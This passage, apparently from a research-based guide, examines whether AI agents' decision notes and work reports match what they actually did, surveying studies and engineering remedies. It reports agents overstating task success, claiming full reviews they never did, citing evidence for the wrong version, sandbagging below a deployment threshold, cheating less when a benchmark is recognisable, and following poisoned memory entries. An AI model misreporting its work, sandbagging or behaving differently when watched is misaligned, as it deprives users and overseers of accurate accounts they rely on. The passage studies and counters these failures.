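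Anthropic also ran about 4,100 sessions in which one model probed another in simulated scenarios and a third scored the behaviour. Mythos 5.1 less often claimed falsely to have completed tasks than earlier models did. It also flattered users less and made up inputs, such as user requests, much less often. It was broadly similar to recent models on the remaining measures of misleading users, which include leaving out important facts and failing to disclose its own bad or lazy work. This suggests that Anthropic has made more progress on false statements than on omissions, which are harder for a reader of notes to spot. Anthropic acknowledges that these sessions have limited coverage of very long runs, and that compaction can change how a model acts.

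Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 on November 9. Two days later, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, described some quick tests of the new model on a benchmark that tempts agents to cheat. The grader flagged a few runs. Although peralice was actively looking for cheating, peralice at first believed what the model had written about its solutions and blamed faults in the grader. A closer look showed that the grader was correct. The model had described its solutions with numbers slightly different from those in its code, and the differences changed what the solutions did.

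The same tests give reason to doubt measured rates in general. In one environment, Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. peralice stresses that these results are tentative. If they hold up, a newer model may behave better in tests it can recognise than in an ordinary overnight run.

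### Auditing each claim against a tool result

The simplest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt. Anthropic's guide to Fable 5 recommends telling the model to check each claim against a tool result from the current session before it reports progress. The model should report only work it has evidence for and say what it hasn't yet verified. If tests failed, it should include the output, and if it skipped a step, it should say so. Anthropic reports that in its testing this instruction "nearly eliminated fabricated status reports", even on tasks designed to produce them.

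The guide gives no figures for this result, such as the number of tasks or the fabrication rate without the instruction, and doesn't explain how the test was designed or how Anthropic decided that a report was fabricated. The result is still plausible, because the instruction changes what the model does before it writes. An agent about to write that it ran the queue benchmark twice has to look for two results in its context, and if it finds only one, it can easily see what to correct.

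The instruction improves accuracy but does little for faithfulness, because no tool result contains the reason for a choice. In the job-queue entry, the agent can trace "the median wait was 9 milliseconds" to a line of output, but not "I chose A because of the wait". An agent might even choose its reasons to suit the audit, citing a measured difference in speed and leaving out a habit it has no evidence for.

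Compaction also weakens the check. If the benchmark output has left the context window, the agent has to reopen the results file or rerun the script, because a summary of the output is not a tool result. The engineer could add an instruction to do this before repeating a figure from a summary. The agent also checks its own work with the same assumptions it had when it did the work. For verification in general, Anthropic finds that separate agents with a fresh context tend to do better than self-critique.

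### Training a separate honest report

OpenAI's "confessions" method changes the incentives in training. After the model gives its main answer, a system message prompts it for a second output, the confession. In it, the model lists the explicit and implicit instructions that its answer should have satisfied, assesses whether the answer satisfied each one, and notes any ambiguities or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. That score never affects the reward for the main answer, so a model that admits to cheating keeps whatever reward the cheating earned.

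Barak and colleagues give an example of why this should favour honesty. Suppose a coding problem is so hard that a genuine attempt would pass the tests 10% of the time, while a trick would fool the grader 50% of the time. A model trained for reward will learn the trick. Suppose a lie in the confession would also fool its judge 50% of the time. Admitting the trick is easy, since the model can point to the lines of code that perform it. If the judge can verify such an admission more than 50% of the time, honesty earns more reward than lying.

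OpenAI tested this on a version of GPT-5 Thinking, using tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess 4.4% of the time. From OpenAI's wording, this appears to be a share of all cases, so the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed would be higher. If the model had misbehaved in a fifth of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess about 22% of its misbehaviour. Most of the failures to confess came from real confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model hadn't noticed.

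In the word-count experiment, OpenAI trained the confessions with the same weak judge that the model had learned to fool in its main answers. The confessions nevertheless became more accurate as the answers got worse, and by the end the model confessed to nearly all of its failures. OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept, since it used relatively little computation and data.

In the follow-up, Barak and colleagues found that training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because even the untrained model rarely reported misbehavior that hadn't occurred. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to state outright that it had failed an objective, where previously it might have expressed uncertainty.

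These results concern accuracy. The argument for honesty also depends on evidence that the judge can check, and there is often no such evidence for the reasons a note gives. In the billing case, the log is consistent with either the payment history or the row-count test being the reason for keeping both accounts. The judge would give either explanation about the same reward, so training would not favour the true one.

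One of OpenAI's tests suggests that this gap is real. It measures whether a model sandbags, meaning it deliberately gives wrong answers, after learning that OpenAI won't deploy it if it scores above 50%. On this test, training appeared to make confessions worse. When Barak and colleagues read the cases, they found that the model usually admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not explicitly say that it had done so to stay below the threshold.

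Barak and colleagues also gave confessions to a monitor, a program that tries to detect what influenced a model's answer, such as a hint in the prompt. In many cases the monitor did worse with confessions than with reasoning traces, though confessions sometimes helped. They consider these tests an imperfect match for confessions, which are meant to report wrongdoing. But readers of a decision note want to know what influenced a choice, so the result matters more here than it might for OpenAI's purposes.

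Training a model to admit factual errors can also lead it to admit hidden objectives. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer was right. They then gave it long tasks with a secret second objective, such as booking only one airline despite the cost, and told it to conceal that objective. The original model always denied having such an objective, while the trained one nearly always admitted it. The F1 score, which combines the share of secret objectives caught with the share of admissions that were true, rose from 0 to 0.98.

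However, the secret objective was in the system prompt, so the model only had to disclose text already in its context window. It also admitted to the objective whether or not it had carried it out. Li and colleagues therefore made the model more honest about its instructions, which is useful, but their results don't show that it could identify what caused a particular choice. The model also disclosed more detail, and denied or refused less often, when they began with a multiple-choice question rather than a free-form one. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* likewise found that confession rates varied greatly across its three questions and 14 implanted quirks.

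The engineer can't train her agent, but she can use the format of a confession. At the end of the run, she could ask the agent to list every requirement in the specification, with a verdict and evidence for each, and then its judgement calls. This format would suit the final report better than the decision log because it covers what the agent delivered. Without the training, she should expect it to work least well when she most needs it, on a night when the agent has cut corners.

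## How keeping notes changes the run

An agent that keeps notes usually rereads them, so the notes can change the run they describe. They carry information, including mistakes, from one session to the next. Having to write down a reason may also change what the agent chooses.

### What the next session gets from the file

In Mishra-Sharma's cosmology project, Claude worked on a shared computing cluster, where a job ends when its time runs out (48 hours in the sample script). Suppose this happens just after Claude has abandoned Tsit5, the numerical method that failed in the sample changelog entry. The next session starts with an empty context window and, without notes, has only the code for the replacement. Because Tsit5 is a common choice and needs less work per step, Claude might switch back to it and spend hours rediscovering the problem. Mishra-Sharma suggests starting the session by telling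 Claude to read CHANGELOG.md and pick up the next task. Claude then reads the entry on Tsit5 before changing any code and has good reason not to switch back.

Over a few days, Claude came within one per cent of the reference program's results. Mishra-Sharma did not repeat the project without the file, so we don't know how much the notes contributed.

The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), about a family of models that operate desktop programs and websites, describes a more structured arrangement. The agent has a tool for saving short notes of facts, constraints, decisions, corrections, precautions or checkpoints. In one example, it finds the total of overdue invoices in a workbook, saves it as a note and later uses it in a report. The software keeps these notes apart from the compaction summary and feeds the active ones back to the model, so the agent doesn't have to remember to open a file.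 A new note can replace an outdated one.

Other researchers have compared agents with and without notes, and the results vary widely. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to keep files during long shopping, coding and research tasks. Blanking those files at the first context reset lowered average success by 14.1 percentage points, and replacing them with notes from an unrelated task lowered it by 11.5 points. In *Mobile-Agent-RAG* (2025), removing the note-taker from a system that operates phones cut its success rate to 20%, because most of its long tasks require information from earlier steps.

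The gains were much smaller in *UltraCUA* (2025), where training a computer-operating model with memory blocks raised its success rate from 25.4% to 27.0%. *WebChoreArena* (2025) offered web-browsing agents a scratchpad for tasks with a lot to remember, but it made no significant difference. GPT-5 used it in only 12 of 169 tasks. Some agents checked it unnecessarily, or went to unrelated pages afterwards and failed the task.

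Notes seem to help most when the agent can't easily recover the information and knows how to use the file. Luo and colleagues have some evidence that using notes well is a skill. When they left the model's memory-writing responses out of the training signal, average success was 21.1% instead of 54.4%. Current large models may already have much of this skill, but an engineer can't assume that an agent will use a notes file well just because she asked for one.

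### Causing later actions without explaining earlier ones

Luo and colleagues blanked the files and showed that notes can cause later actions. *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) showed the same for individual entries. The researchers ran 13 Claude Opus 4.7 agents on a simulated island for thirty hours each, without assigning a goal. The agents' context reset every hour, but their files survived. The researchers then tested the agents on set goals, such as building a tall tower. Deleting the entries on a technique made agents worse at the goal that needed it, while deleting an entry that recorded a false belief improved their performance.

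Such tests don't show that a note accurately records why the agent made the earlier choice. Suppose the agent in the billing case wrote that it kept the duplicate customer accounts to protect payment history, when the real cause was the row-count test. The next night, a new session reads this note, finds duplicate supplier accounts and keeps those too. The engineer deletes the note and reruns the second night, and this time the agent merges them. She has shown that the note caused the agent to keep the supplier accounts. To find out why it kept the customer accounts, she would have to remove the row-count test and rerun the first night.

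The new session kept the suppliers to protect payment history, so the reason that was false for the first decision is true for the second. The engineer could easily take this as confirmation of the original note, since the agent is now behaving as the note would lead her to expect.

The word "faithfulness" can add to the confusion. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "experience faithfulness" for how far an agent's behaviour depends on the past experience it receives. An agent that acts on a note can be faithful in this sense even if the reason stated in the note wasn't the real one.

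Zhao and colleagues tampered with two kinds of memory: full records of past runs and short lessons drawn from them. Agents usually did much worse when the full records were missing or irrelevant, but corrupting the lessons or replacing them with strings of symbols often made little difference. In one system that supplied only lessons, removing them lowered success, but garbling them had little effect. The researchers attribute this partly to vague lessons and partly to models giving more weight to the immediate context. On some tasks, the model's existing knowledge was also sufficient.

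A decision note is a short summary too, so an agent may ignore it. But an entry like the one on Tsit5 is specific to the project, which makes it much easier to apply than a general lesson.

### How a mistake spreads

Suppose at 01:00 the billing agent writes "nothing else uses the old account numbers" after searching only one of two code folders. By 03:00 compaction has removed the search from its context, but the note is still in the file. The agent deletes the column of old numbers, rewrites the invoice template without it, and adds a note that the template is safe because nothing uses the old numbers. In the morning, the refund program in the other folder fails. The original claim would have taken a minute to check, but the agent has since relied on it for two changes and another note.

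Similarly, one agent on the island had recorded as fact that it could not place a certain rock. Much later it tried again at a greater height and succeeded, then used the rock as a step for climbing. It was lucky to retry, because the agents in that experiment rarely deleted anything from their files.

Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026), in *The Compliance Trap*, planted bad advice in the memory of web-browsing agents. The advice was plausible and named real controls on the page, but following it led to the wrong result. Five models followed it at the first step in 63% to 72% of tasks. More capable models complied about as often, but their success rates fell more when they did. On the tasks where Qwen3.5-27B complied, it succeeded 23.5% of the time, compared with 49.0% on the same tasks without the advice. The weakest model's success rate fell only from 23.4% to 21.3%, which could be chance.

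Agents seldom recovered after a wrong turn. For Qwen3.5-27B, seeing the advice at every step also did more harm than seeing it once, which is worrying for a notes file that an agent keeps rereading. The researchers designed these memories to mislead, so an ordinary notes file should contain far less misleading advice. The advice was also specific, which may explain why agents followed it but ignored the vaguer lessons in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. Specific notes are useful when correct but probably more dangerous than vague ones when wrong.

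A note that was correct when the agent wrote it can also go out of date. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a calendar service that renames its "attendees" field to "guests" without warning. An agent that has used the service before still writes "attendees", even though the current tool definition lists "guests". The service accepts the request and saves an event with no participants, but the agent tells the user it has scheduled the meeting.

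In one set of tests, the documentation gave the range of a value, such as a priority from 1 to 4, but not its meaning. Agents with no experience of the service succeeded 63% of the time, those with up-to-date experience always succeeded, and those with outdated experience succeeded 23% of the time. The experience came from an earlier task in the conversation, but Xu and colleagues found the same kind of failure with memory files. Experienced agents checked the documentation before their first change in at most 6% of runs. When the documentation was complete, agents reported success at the end of 347 of 348 failed runs, so the final report would have repeated the mistake.

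Announcing the update barely helped. NorthCUA's replaceable notes would help only if the agent noticed that something had changed. More promisingly, agents copy checks as well as mistakes. When the researchers gave agents a hand-written history that included a step for checking the result, most of the harm disappeared. A note that records how the agent verified a claim might therefore lead later sessions to verify it again, though this experiment used histories of past actions rather than decision notes.

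### Checking a claim before saving it

*Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes SAVER, a method meant to catch unsupported statements before an agent acts on them or stores them. The model first works through a question in four styles, such as stating its assumptions first or starting from the evidence. The software selects two of the four attempts, favouring attempts whose reasoning differs because they are less likely to share a mistake. An auditor then checks each step for six kinds of fault, including missing assumptions, circular arguments and unjustified conclusions. The model repairs only the faulty steps, and the audit repeats for up to ten rounds.

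In one case, a model was asked how many people an arena could seat. In one attempt, it estimated 3,500 to 4,000 and settled on 3,700. The auditor flagged this as unjustified, and the model replaced the guess with a figure from a source it had retrieved. Without the audit, an agent might have saved 3,700 to its memory, where it would look like any other fact.

Yuan and colleagues tested SAVER on six question-answering benchmarks. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several sources, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model using SAVER produced reasoning with no detected faults 81% of the time, compared with 25% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 34% for SAVER without the repairs. The repairs did not increase the share of exactly correct answers, which was 43.7% with them and 44.0% without.

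The method probably works less well than these results suggest, because the researchers used the same auditing procedure to guide the repairs and to score the reasoning. They call reasoning "faithful" when the available evidence supports each step, so a well-supported reason would pass even if it had nothing to do with the agent's choice. They also used small models on short tasks, so the results can't show how much damage the audit would prevent in an overnight run. Checking a statement before saving it is still sensible, since a mistake is easiest to fix before other work depends on it.

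### Whether giving a reason changes the choice

Requiring an agent to write its reason before it acts may affect what it decides. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) studied a related question using reasoning traces, which a model also writes before it chooses. Their model reads part of a group conversation and decides whether an assistant should speak or stay silent. Speaking is the right choice about 13% of the time. They scored the decisions with macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives both options equal weight.

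A version of Qwen3-8B that answered directly scored 0.620, while one that reasoned first scored 0.536. The reasoning version missed 58% of the moments when it should have spoken, compared with 8% for the direct version. Mendi and Bent conclude that there is a trade-off between making good decisions and having reasoning to inspect.

This is weaker evidence against explanations than it first appears, because the direct version had been trained on the task and the reasoning version had not. Without that training, the same model scored only 0.096 when it answered directly, because it chose to speak almost every time. Reasoning therefore helped the untrained model a great deal, and it also helped two other open-weight models. But it lowered the trained version's score to 0.367 and GPT-5.1's from 0.436 to 0.288, as GPT-5.1 interrupted more often.

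Reasoning changed these models' decisions, for better or worse depending on the model and its training. Some of this effect came from the format alone. When Mendi and Bent replaced part of the reasoning with neutral filler, many decisions changed, though they found that the content itself also had a modest effect.

*MemGUI-Agent* (2026) reports a benefit from a different kind of explanation. Adding a self-describing step to an agent that operates phones raised its first-attempt success rate on 40 tasks from 5% to 25%. Adding memory actions instead raised it to 17.5%. The descriptions may have helped by giving the agent better text to work from later, so this isn't direct evidence that stating a reason for a choice improves that choice.

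None of these experiments used decision notes, but they give the engineer reason to expect that notes will have some effect. In the job-queue case, having to write down what would reverse its choice could make the agent notice that library A loses waiting invoices in a restart, and pick B instead. She would welcome that change, but if she later stops asking for notes, the agent may not keep making the same choices.

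### What it costs

Writing notes takes few tokens. The job-queue entry is roughly 250 tokens long, so forty like it would total about 10,000, which a model can use reasoning about a single hard step. Reading notes back takes more tokens over time, because each new session has to process the file again and keep it in its context window. On the island, the agents' memory files grew roughly steadily throughout the thirty hours. NorthCUA's software limits how much of the notes it returns to the model. Notes can also save some work. The UltraCUA model took slightly fewer steps with its memory blocks.

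Most of the extra computation in keeping notes goes to checking them. Xu and colleagues found that having agents check the stored result after each change worked, but took more than twice as many model calls. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that repeated audits take more computation than a single pass, especially when the reasoning is short. For an overnight run, the engineer could ask for checks only on claims that later work will depend on, such as the one about the old account numbers.

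## Do the notes match what the agent did?

An engineer reading an agent's notes would like to rely on them without checking the execution log. Four studies from the autumn of 2026 compared agents' accounts of their work with records of what they did, but all four examined reports written at the end of a task, not decision notes written along the way. A report has to compress far more than a note does, and compaction may have removed some of the details by the time the agent writes it. Still, the same model writes both for the same reader, so many of the faults in reports probably occur in notes too.

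### How much of the work a report mentions

Reports leave out most of what an agent does. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The sessions come from a public collection called SWE-chat and contain 355,942 tool calls. The researchers took the agent's last message in each session as its report, used a language model to split it into separate claims, and looked for the logged action that each claim referred to. They define omission as the share of actions that no claim refers to:

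> omission = 1 − (logged actions matched by a claim ÷ all logged actions)

Across the 5,115 sessions with both a report and a log, omission averaged 0.906, meaning the reports referred to about one in eleven actions on average.

Length alone accounts for nearly all of this omission. The median session had 59 actions, the median report made four claims, and the researchers matched each claim to at most one action. A report with four claims can therefore cover at most 4 of 59 actions (6.8%), so it would omit at least 93.2% of them even if every claim were true and well chosen. The median omission was 94.9%, which corresponds to covering three of 59 actions. The average is lower because reports on short sessions can cover a larger share of the work.

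The matching rule also undercounts what a reader learns. If the billing agent wrote that it had updated all twelve invoice templates, the engineer would know about twelve edits, but the rule would count only one. The formula also gives reading a file the same weight as deleting a database table. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich accept that a complete report would be as long as the log, and they want to know what a shorter one leaves out, but omission can't measure that. Omission is also a poor warning sign, because it was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

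Their second measure, recoverability, is how much of the log a reader could reconstruct from the report. They gave a model only the report and asked it to list the actions the report implied, using six broad types such as reading, writing and running commands. The lists' F1 scores against the logs had an average of 0.202 and a median of 0.143.

The length of the list also limits this score, because the researchers told the model not to add likely guesses. For a session of 59 actions, a list of four correct actions would score 2 × 4 ÷ (4 + 59), or 0.127. The typical report therefore scored about the same as an entirely correct list of four or five actions.

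*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a fairer test, which held the length fixed. An agent worked through 37 bug-fixing tasks in four stages: investigating, writing a fix, testing it and assessing the remaining risks. At the end of each stage, the researchers generated questions about the state of the work, such as what had failed and why. A model answered 92.7% of the questions correctly when it could read everything in the agent's context, and 52.0% when it could read only the agent's reports up to that point.

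The researchers then had a model with access to the full record rewrite the reports at about the same total length. This raised the score from 67% to 75% on the cases they could compare. The original reports could therefore have used their space better, although the gain is small compared with a gap of about 40 points. The rewriting model also had more help than an agent usually gets at the end of a long run.

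Decisions made up 3.7% of the information that readers failed to recover from the reports, and rejected options another 3.5%. Most of the rest was facts about the code, failures and progress. These shares depend partly on how many questions concerned decisions, so their small size doesn't show that decisions survive well in reports. An automatic classifier judged that the reports failed to convey about 70% of the lost decisions and rejected options.

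### Drift towards the plan

An agent that departs from its plan may still describe its work as if it had followed the plan. Suppose the billing agent planned to read the old database's structure, write an import script and run a row count. It read two files and edited the script twice, but never ran the count. It then reported that it had written the script and checked the counts.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich devised a "repair index" to detect this. They convert the plan (P), the log (L) and the report (R) into sequences of the six action types. LCS(A, B) is the length of the longest series of items that appears in both A and B in the same order, with gaps allowed. They then calculate two quantities, where |P| is the number of planned steps and |R| the number of claims in the report:

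> divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) ÷ |P|
>
> repair = LCS(R, P) ÷ |R| − LCS(R, L) ÷ |R|

In the example, the plan is "read, write, run", the log is "read, read, write, write", and the report is "write, run". Two of the three planned steps are in the log, so divergence is one third. Both claims in the report match the plan, but only one matches the log, so repair is 1 − 0.5, or 0.5. A positive repair value means the report matches the plan more closely than it matches the logged work.

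Reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. Among the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median repair index was zero, and 38.7% of sessions had a positive index. But the index rose as the log diverged further from the plan (rank correlation 0.55), and the correlation barely changed when the researchers controlled for the lengths of the three sequences. In the sessions that departed furthest from the plan, reports tended to resemble the plan more than the log.

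Some of this rise comes from the way the index works. When divergence is zero, the log contains every planned step in the planned order, so anything in the report that matches the plan also matches the log. Repair then can't be positive, whatever the agent writes. More generally, the index can't exceed the number of planned steps that the agent failed to carry out in order, divided by the number of claims. This limit rises as the agent departs further from the plan, so the index would probably rise somewhat even if agents ignored their plans when writing reports.

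The researchers also classified plans and reports by their wording but log entries by the tool and command, which could make the plans and reports look more alike than they are. None of this forces the index to be positive when divergence is high, so there is probably some real drift, but the correlation isn't a good measure of its size.

A file with a "Deviations" section, like the one Thariq Shihipar asks for, should reduce this problem, because the agent has to state where it departed from the plan. It would not help with a step the agent skipped without noticing, such as the row count.

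### Which claims are wrong

An agent can also report actions it never took, which is different from leaving actions out. In one of Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions, the agent reported that all tests passed, but it had only searched the text of the test files, not run them. In another, it reported pushing its changes to the shared repository, although the last relevant command in the log only checked their status.

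The researchers tried to count such cases by having a language model judge the claims that their matching rules couldn't settle. By this count, 35.3% of all claims were unsupported. They then hand-coded 99 of the claims it had judged, without seeing its verdicts. Their codes matched the judge's verdicts on 56% of these claims, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.185 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect). They rejected 37 of the 66 claims that the judge had accepted and accepted 7 of the 33 that it had rejected.

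Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusions from the 35.3%. They consider it a lower bound because most of the judge's errors favoured the agent. That is plausible, but the judge was wrong on nearly half of the sample, so it is a weak basis even for a lower bound. Their failed check also shows the risk of having one model grade another's notes without testing the grader first.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, relied on human annotation instead. They sampled 435 reports from SWE-chat, with no more than one per session. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the earlier conversation and tool records, and another verified the results. They used "unfaithful" to describe accuracy, and applied it to a claim if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records established. They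 did not count a claim as unfaithful merely because no test had been run. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the reports, or 37.24%.

To find out what kinds of mistakes agents make, they sorted a separate set of 339 claims into four categories. Two of their cases are enough to explain how the categories differ.

In one case, a user wanted an agent to update a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes awaiting approval. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the main repository, while the pull request was linked to the contributor's own copy, so the pull request hadn't changed. This is overstated task success, the most common category, which makes up 69.3% of the claims. If the agent had given the wrong number of passing tests, that would have been a misreported observation, which accounts for 13.3%.

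In the other case, an agent pushed a fix for a live service and reported that it was "deployed and healthy". A health check had indeed succeeded, but for an older version. The old process was still running, and the new version hadn't started. The researchers call this misattributed evidence, which accounts for 8.3% of the claims. If the agent had also named a cause for the original fault without having isolated it, that would have been a faulty technical explanation, the category for the remaining mistakes, with 12.4%. (A claim can belong to more than one category.)

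Both agents could have cited a real result in the evidence line of a decision note. To find the mistake, the engineer would have to check which branch the agent had pushed to, or which version had passed the health check. An evidence line is therefore more useful if it identifies the exact version or file as well as the result.

The mistakes most relevant to decision notes are unsupported causal explanations, in which the agent presents a guess about a cause as an established fact. They are a subtype of faulty technical explanations and account for 25 of the 339 claims. In one case, an agent was working on an app that played no sound. An assessment it had delegated suggested that one audio component might not be receiving any data. The agent then reported as fact that this component produced a stream without audio. It hadn't isolated the component, and later tests didn't settle the question.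 The replacement it wrote compiled, but that didn't show why the original was silent.

A decision note about this might read, "I replaced the component because it produces a silent stream." The note could be faithful, since the agent may well have replaced the component for that reason. It would still be inaccurate about what the agent had established, and an engineer who believed it might avoid a working component in her next project.

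The 25 claims are 7.4% of the set, but this is a poor estimate of how often such explanations occur, because Yang and colleagues included only cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted the mistake. Users are most likely to challenge a claim when something visibly fails, which probably inflates the share of overstated success. A wrong explanation can go unchallenged for months if the repair happens to work. The 37.24% figure doesn't have this problem, because the researchers annotated the 435 reports without requiring a challenge or an admission.

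### When the agent has to say what it covered

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) comes closest of the four studies to testing a required note. In its OverclaimBench tests, an agent reviews a large set of files and writes a one-page brief, and the prompt asks it to say how it scoped the review. This is much like asking for the "not verified" line in a decision note.

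The five tasks have between 100 and 519 files each. Three involve reviewing code, one involves checking mathematical proofs, and one involves planning a software team's work from its backlog. The researchers ran twelve models 20 times on each task. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. The agents had working tools and were under no pressure to mislead. Even the largest set of files would fill only 76% of the smallest context window among the eight proprietary models, so those models had room to read everything.

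A file counts as covered if the agent saw one line that appears in no other file, even in a search result. Under this very lenient rule, agents still missed at least one file in 67.9% of runs. A model judge then compared the agent's account of its work with the list of files it had and hadn't touched. In 19.6% of the incomplete runs, the agent admitted that its coverage was partial. In 52.8%, it explicitly claimed a complete review, and in 27.5%, it neither claimed one nor disclosed the gap. Smyth and colleagues call the last two groups misleading. Together they make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs, or about 55% of all runs.

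These figures leave out some overclaims because the rule is lenient. An agent could see one line of each file, claim to have read everything word for word, and still count as having covered every file. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent read less than half of the lines.

In one proof review, Claude Sonnet 5 claimed to have read all 240 proofs in full but had opened only one. Claude Opus 5 gave a much better account of the same task. It had read 74 proofs line by line, reported how many came from each folder, and described a large unread group as "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

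Undisclosed gaps are harder to catch. In a review of a payments service, GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" and listed the parts it had inspected. According to Smyth and colleagues, every number in the statement was true. But compiling a file doesn't put its contents into the agent's context, and the agent had never opened 85 of the 221. Anthropic's instruction to check each claim against a tool result wouldn't have helped, because no claim was false. It would be better to ask the agent how many files it opened out of the total, which the engineer can compare with the log.

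The researchers had planted between one and four defects in each set of files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. Agents mostly missed defects because they hadn't read the relevant lines, not because of the false claim itself. They reported 83.2% of defects when they had seen all the lines needed to identify them, and only 1.8% otherwise. But the claim of a complete review gave the user no reason to look again.

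Agents that admitted to partial coverage did even worse, missing 76.8% of the defects. This was partly because many of those runs were proof reviews, where defects were harder to find. Users who read their notes would at least know that the search was unfinished and where to look next.

In long runs, the main agent often hands part of the work to other agents, called subagents. In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents. With subagents, incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The researchers conclude that delegation doesn't improve honesty. That is true of the reviews that remained incomplete, but the total number of misleading reviews still fell, from about 276 to 183. The share may have risen because the main agent doesn't know what its subagents skipped.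 Smyth and colleagues cite Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

These rates don't apply to agents' work in general. The researchers designed the tasks to require a thorough search because simpler ones didn't reliably produce overclaims, and developed them mainly by testing Claude Opus. The models also predate Fable 5.2 and GPT-6. But even though the prompt asked directly about coverage, most agents with something to disclose didn't disclose it, so a "not verified" heading in a notes file is unlikely to be enough by itself.

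### Why the rates differ

An earlier study gives a lower figure from ordinary use. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 real sessions for episodes in which a developer objected to or corrected something the agent had done. They found 16,118 such episodes, and the agent had misreported its own work in 22.58% of them. In one episode, a user asked for a full check of a task, and the agent replied that all ten parts were complete. In the next message, the user reported an error caused by a missing database column.

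The 22.58% is a share of these episodes, not of sessions. It amounts to roughly 3,640 cases, so at most 18% of the sessions contained one. The share rose between early 2025 and April 2026, even though developers objected less often overall. The rise may partly reflect the growing use of agents that run in a terminal, where misreporting makes up a larger share of the problems. The rise was not statistically significant within terminal sessions alone or within code editor sessions alone.

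| Source | What the figure counts | Figure | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich | Logged actions that a report refers to | 9.4% | Mostly reflects the length of reports |
| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich | Claims that a model judge called unsupported | 35.3% | The judge failed a check by hand |
| Yang and colleagues | Reports with at least one false or unsupported claim | 37.24% | A report with more claims has more chances to contain one |
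| Smyth and colleagues | Incomplete reviews with a misleading account of coverage | 80.4% | Leaves out complete reviews; tasks chosen to be demanding |
| Tang and colleagues | Misreporting as a share of problems that developers raised | 22.58% | Leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed or mentioned |

An average of these figures would be meaningless because they are shares of different things. Suppose the billing agent makes six claims in its report, and one of them, that it checked every table, is false. Yang and colleagues would count one unfaithful report out of one, while a count by claim would give one in six. If the engineer never noticed the false claim, Tang and colleagues would find nothing. If the agent had checked every table, it would have had no gap to hide, so Smyth and colleagues would have excluded the run when calculating their 80.4%.

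Yang and colleagues found unfaithful claims in 162 of 435 reports (37%), but the share of claims that were unfaithful is much lower. Of those 162 reports, 62 had one unfaithful claim, 43 had two and 57 had three or more, which makes at least 319 in total. Across 409 of the 435 reports, the researchers could settle whether 2,356 claims were faithful, so the rate per claim is probably above one in eight.

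The reported rate of mismatches also depends on what counts as one. Anthropic's classifier, which flagged fewer than 1% of training episodes, checked only for clear contradictions. Yang and colleagues also counted claims that went beyond the evidence, which are much more common than invented ones.

The studies of real sessions also share data, so they confirm each other less strongly than they seem to. Yang and colleagues used SWE-chat, as did Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, and it supplied 5,785 of the sessions that Tang and colleagues searched. Yang and colleagues also started their taxonomy from 1,221 of the cases that Tang and colleagues had labelled as misreporting. The SWE-chat sessions date from January to April 2026 and mostly involve Claude Code, so they describe the agents of that period better than current ones. They also come from developers who agreed to publish their logs.

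The 37.24% figure is probably the engineer's most useful starting point, because it comes from ordinary work and doesn't depend on anyone having complained. She should expect a higher rate after a night of tedious or incomplete work.

### What may carry over to running notes

Xu, Zhang and colleagues found some evidence that a record written in instalments preserves more than a single closing message. A model that read only the agent's latest report answered 23.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 52.0% when it read all the reports so far. The full set was about two and a half times as long and covered earlier stages that the latest report might have had no reason to repeat, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of when the reports were written. Still, an engineer who has only a final report is in much the same position as the model that read only the latest one.

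The agent still had the missing information. When the researchers questioned a copy of it at each stage, the copy answered 93.6% of the questions correctly. So the agent could have put much of this in its notes before compaction removed it, and the engineer can learn a lot by asking the agent direct questions while the session is intact, provided she knows what to ask.

A short entry may not be enough, though. Two annotators labeled a sample of the information that readers had failed to recover. One judged that the reports had mentioned about 55% of it but in too little detail to answer the question, and the other put that share at about 59%. Both estimates are uncertain enough that the true share could be below half. In one case, the agent wrote that it had tested its work with a fake database program, but didn't identify the two scripts it had written or explain what each one did.

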